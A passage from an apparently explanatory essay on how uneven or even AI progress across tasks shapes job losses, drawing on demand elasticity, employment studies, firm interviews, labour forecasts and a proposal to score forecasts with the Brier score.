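| 1.5 | 141% | 85% |

Employment falls in every row of the last column, and the elasticity would have to be about 1.9 to keep employment level. If firms also had to pay for the AI, or kept some of the savings as profit, the price would be higher still and job loss more likely.

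The elasticity of demand differs between products and can change over time. Few people would file more tax returns if the price halved, but a firm may translate documents it previously left untranslated if translation becomes cheaper. A growing market also helps protect jobs, as it has in radiology, where an ageing population has increased demand.

Extra demand for a cheaper service can protect jobs, but this protection could be weaker if AI progress is even. Some of the extra demand comes from customers who switch from something else. If translation, bookkeeping and design all became cheaper at the same time, customers would have less reason to switch between them. Forecasts that use a demand elasticity from a case where only one service became cheaper would probably overestimate the extra demand.

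### How the pattern changes the timetable

Suppose three office occupations each have one remaining task that AI can't do reliably, and firms stop needing the workers once AI succeeds at that task 95% of the time. The warning period is the time AI takes to go from 80% to 95%, when the threat should be obvious to the workers. Of the annual gains in the table, 0.41 is the MIT group's estimate for office tasks, 2.0 is what METR's latest doubling time implies for software, and 0.1 is invented.

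| Pattern | Success today | Gain in log-odds per year | Years until 95% | Years of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even level and rate | 70% in all three | 0.41 in all three | 5 in all three | 3.8 in all three |
| Uneven level only | 85%, 70%, 30% | 0.41 in all three | 3, 5, 9 | 3.8 in all three |
| Uneven rate | 70% in all three | 2.0, 0.41, 0.1 | 1, 5, 21 | 0.8, 3.8, 16 |
| Abrupt gain | 70% in all three | Almost none, then a jump | Hard to predict | A few months |

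If AI's ability and rate of improvement are even across tasks, nobody in the example loses a job for five years. Then firms stop needing all three kinds of worker at about the same time, so retraining for one of the other occupations wouldn't help. Mertens and colleagues argue from their ratings of office work that governments probably have several years to prepare, but that policies designed to rescue a few narrow occupations won't be enough, because AI is improving at written tasks in general.

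Job loss stays low early on only if checking AI's work takes a long time. In the ten-task example, where checking was quick, an AI that succeeded 70% of the time doubled output per worker. If the price halved and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, employment would fall by 29% before AI had mastered any task.

If AI improves at uneven rates across tasks, workers in the fastest-changing occupation have about nine months' warning, while those in the slowest could have time to finish their careers. People can move to tasks where AI is improving slowly, either in another occupation or within their own job, which protects them as long as there is enough of that work. If too many people move into it, pay can collapse, as it does in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*.

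How much warning firms get affects how they cut jobs. If 15% of a firm's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, its workforce halves in a little over four years without layoffs. In nine months, the same policy would shrink it by only 12%. Gradual progress should therefore lead mainly to unfilled vacancies, and abrupt gains to layoffs, if firms respond as quickly as AI improves. If firms take years to adopt AI, even an abrupt gain could affect workers slowly.

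### What employment data show

By late 2026, researchers had found more evidence of slower hiring than of layoffs. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* measures exposure partly by actual use. A task counts towards an occupation's coverage if a language model could in theory double its speed and people use Claude for it often enough in their jobs. The measure weights each task by the time it takes, and counts use that assists a person half as much as use that fully automates the task. Coverage is 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry keyers. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations with no coverage.

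Anthropic used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest coverage and among workers with none. The gap between the two groups hardly changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This rules out disastrous job losses but not moderate ones, because Anthropic estimates that it could miss a rise of less than about one percentage point in the high-coverage group's unemployment rate, relative to the other group. In a US workforce of roughly 170 million, one percent of the high-coverage quarter is about 400,000 people.

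The method is also better at finding uneven effects than even ones. If AI raised unemployment equally in both groups, for instance because displaced office workers took restaurant jobs that others would have had, the gap would stay the same. Before ChatGPT, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average than the other group and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, so a recession or a change in interest rates could also affect the two groups differently.

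Anthropic found a possible effect on workers aged 22 to 25. The rate at which they started new jobs in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month. The rate for highly exposed occupations fell by an average of 14% from its 2022 level, though this result was barely statistically significant. It did not fall for older workers. Some young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to university. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat, but the survey often records no occupation for people looking for their first job.

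The best-known evidence on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. It used data from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 6–16%, which it attributed mainly to slower hiring. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed stable or grew, and other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

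Uneven ability within an occupation would produce this result if AI did junior tasks well and senior tasks badly. But firms that want to cut costs for any reason often stop hiring beginners first, because it is easier than dismissing experienced staff. The timing is also ambiguous, because the effects SIEPR describes began in 2022, when AI was much weaker and interest rates were rising quickly. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, notes that the Stanford researchers themselves leave open how much of the gap AI caused.

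Others doubt that the data show much. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution measured how the mix of occupations had changed since November 2022. They found no "discernible disruption", and most of the shifts had already begun in 2021, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune. In a separate review of the research, Brookings judged the evidence inconclusive and thought it premature to claim harm to particular groups of workers. However, the mix of occupations is a coarse measure. It would barely change for years if firms hired fewer junior programmers and kept all the senior ones.

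AI could also affect pay before it affects employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by two economists at the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of Claude use to measure AI adoption. It estimated that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in exposed occupations and found no detectable effect on employment. One reason for caution is that low-paid, in-person workers, who are mostly unexposed, got unusually large pay rises after the pandemic, so wage growth in exposed office jobs would have looked weak by comparison even without AI.

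### What firms say they are doing

Statistics on whole occupations can't show why a firm left a job unfilled, so for *Working with AI*, Anthropic's researchers carried out 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. Neely reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, ten had hired more, mostly to introduce the tools, and only two described eliminating a job that someone held. Most of the companies that hired less expected to grow without the extra staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who had resigned.

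One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with AI. Outsourced work was easier to cut. Nine companies reduced outsourcing of software development, customer service, legal work and similar tasks, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Many of the contractors who lost work were abroad, so US employment statistics wouldn't count them.

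The interviews also show firms moving people towards bottleneck tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that some companies moved staff to code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions, which had to keep up with much faster coding. Others gave one person a whole workflow to run. Uneven progress should produce these changes, because firms would have no reason to move people to particular tasks if AI were equally good at everything.

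The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for the US economy. All 58 were paying customers of the company that interviewed them, so firms that had tried AI and given up were presumably missing. Managers may also prefer to credit AI for a hiring freeze that weak sales would have caused anyway. On the other hand, managers have little reason to tell an AI supplier about layoffs, so the interviews may understate layoffs.

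The shift away from junior staff has been sharp at Anthropic, where the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). The junior share of all its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. But the company tripled in size in a year, so if its technical staff grew at the same pace, it employed about twice as many junior technical staff as before. In an April survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

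One interviewee said that Claude had changed what Anthropic needed from performance engineers, who make software run faster, almost overnight. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan. But Anthropic is a poor guide to ordinary employers, because it uses its own models heavily and is famous enough that it can usually hire experienced people when it wants them.

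Cutting junior hiring causes a problem only later, because today's juniors would be doing the bottleneck tasks in ten years. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in results by writing and defending database queries. Some firms are trying to teach judgement in other ways, such as the law firms Huxiu describes, where junior and senior lawyers review AI's drafts together. If AI stays weak at the bottleneck tasks, firms that hire no beginners may run short of people to do them, but if AI catches up first, those firms will have saved the cost of training people for work that no longer exists.

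### Forecasts and the patterns behind them

Forecasters disagree about job loss partly because they expect different patterns of progress. Mertens and colleagues project gradual gains across nearly all written work. They forecast that 88–97% of AI output will be usable in 2030, and that by about 2035 almost all of it will be as good as an average worker's. They expect many jobs to change rather than disappear, because most combine writing with physical work or dealing with people.

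In *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, progress is uneven at first and then extremely fast everywhere. AI masters coding, then AI research, and before the end of 2027 the automated researchers build systems that outperform people at almost everything. By late 2026 in the scenario, junior software engineers are struggling to find work, while people who can manage teams of AI agents earn a great deal. Within months, AI can also do the tasks that displaced workers might move to. Mertens and colleagues describe their projection as less extreme than this.

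The main difference between these forecasts is what happens to the tasks AI does badly once AI speeds up AI research. If AI improves at those tasks only when a developer has a good way to score them, faster research may widen the gaps for a while, and people would keep some work for longer than the scenario implies. If faster research produces systems that learn any task from a few examples, progress will be much faster than the MIT group's trend lines. The fall in junior hiring fits the scenario's account of 2026, but it would also fit continued uneven progress.

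Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Anthropic's economists calculate that if every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, US unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. Unemployment would therefore reach 10–20% if roughly 7–18% of all jobs disappeared and the people who held them kept looking for work.

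Official forecasts are far milder. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation from 2024 to 2034, and Anthropic found that projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of AI coverage. At that rate, programmers' 75% coverage corresponds to 4.5 points less growth over the decade than no coverage. Anthropic notes that the agency's past projections mostly got the direction right but were barely more accurate than extending past trends, which is a serious weakness if AI breaks those trends.

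### The track record

Forecasters of mass job loss have usually been wrong about the date. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years, according to Chicago Booth Review. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was more accurate about the software than about their jobs. A well-known estimate put about a quarter of US jobs at risk of being moved abroad, but a decade later most of those occupations had grown healthily, according to Anthropic.

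Firms have overestimated the effect on their own staff as well. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two annual surveys by the consultancy McKinsey. In the earlier survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the later one, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

Forecasts of AI's abilities can also be too low. In 2025, METR's researchers projected that AI's time horizon would reach a working month no earlier than mid-2028, but at the pace METR reported in November 2026, it would do so in 2027.

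One reason job losses have stayed small may be that firms mostly use AI to produce more, not to save money. In the Anthropic interviews, 55% of the uses with a clear benefit increased output and 19% cut costs, according to Huxiu.

Job losses could still become large even though past warnings were early. If AI is improving evenly at office work and checking its output is expensive, employment should hold up until AI becomes reliable enough, then fall in many occupations within a few years. Small losses in 2026 would be expected under that pattern. They are stronger evidence against forecasts of early, large losses in particular occupations. Amodei's five-year forecast, counted from 2025, runs until 2030.

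### Why extrapolating from exposure is fragile

Lee gives several reasons to distrust the common shortcut of estimating how employment has changed so far in exposed occupations and extending that relationship as AI improves. AI use is hard to measure because the same model may draft emails in one firm and write software in another, and firms keep most of the records private. Official employment data arrive late and contain little about tasks. AI also keeps changing, so a relationship between exposure and jobs that held for a chatbot may not hold for an agent that can work for a day.

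AI can change the demand for workers, but firms also often invest in AI because they can't find enough staff. A hospital short of radiologists has more reason to buy imaging software, so AI use and demand for radiologists could rise together even if the software replaced some of their work. Forecasters who treated AI as the cause would conclude that it creates jobs for radiologists.

Averages over an occupation also don't show how its tasks are divided among workers. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in an occupation. If half the workers do only those tasks and the rest do none of them, only the first group's jobs are at risk. If every worker divides their time equally between the tasks AI can do and the ones it can't, AI can't take over anyone's whole job, though a firm may need fewer people. The exposure score is 50% in both cases. Lee expects scores of this kind to predict too much displacement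 in some jobs and too little reorganisation in others.

Lee proposes that researchers hold regular competitions in which teams use shared data to forecast outcomes such as adoption, pay and employment by occupation. Judges could score the forecasts with a rule such as the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If employment of translators didn't fall by 2028, a forecaster who had given a 90% chance that it would fall would score 0.81, and one who had given 60% would score 0.36. Scoring adoption and hours per task as well would show which step of a forecast had failed. Adoption figures arrive within months, but effects on employment may take years to appear, and statisticians may revise the employment figures after that.
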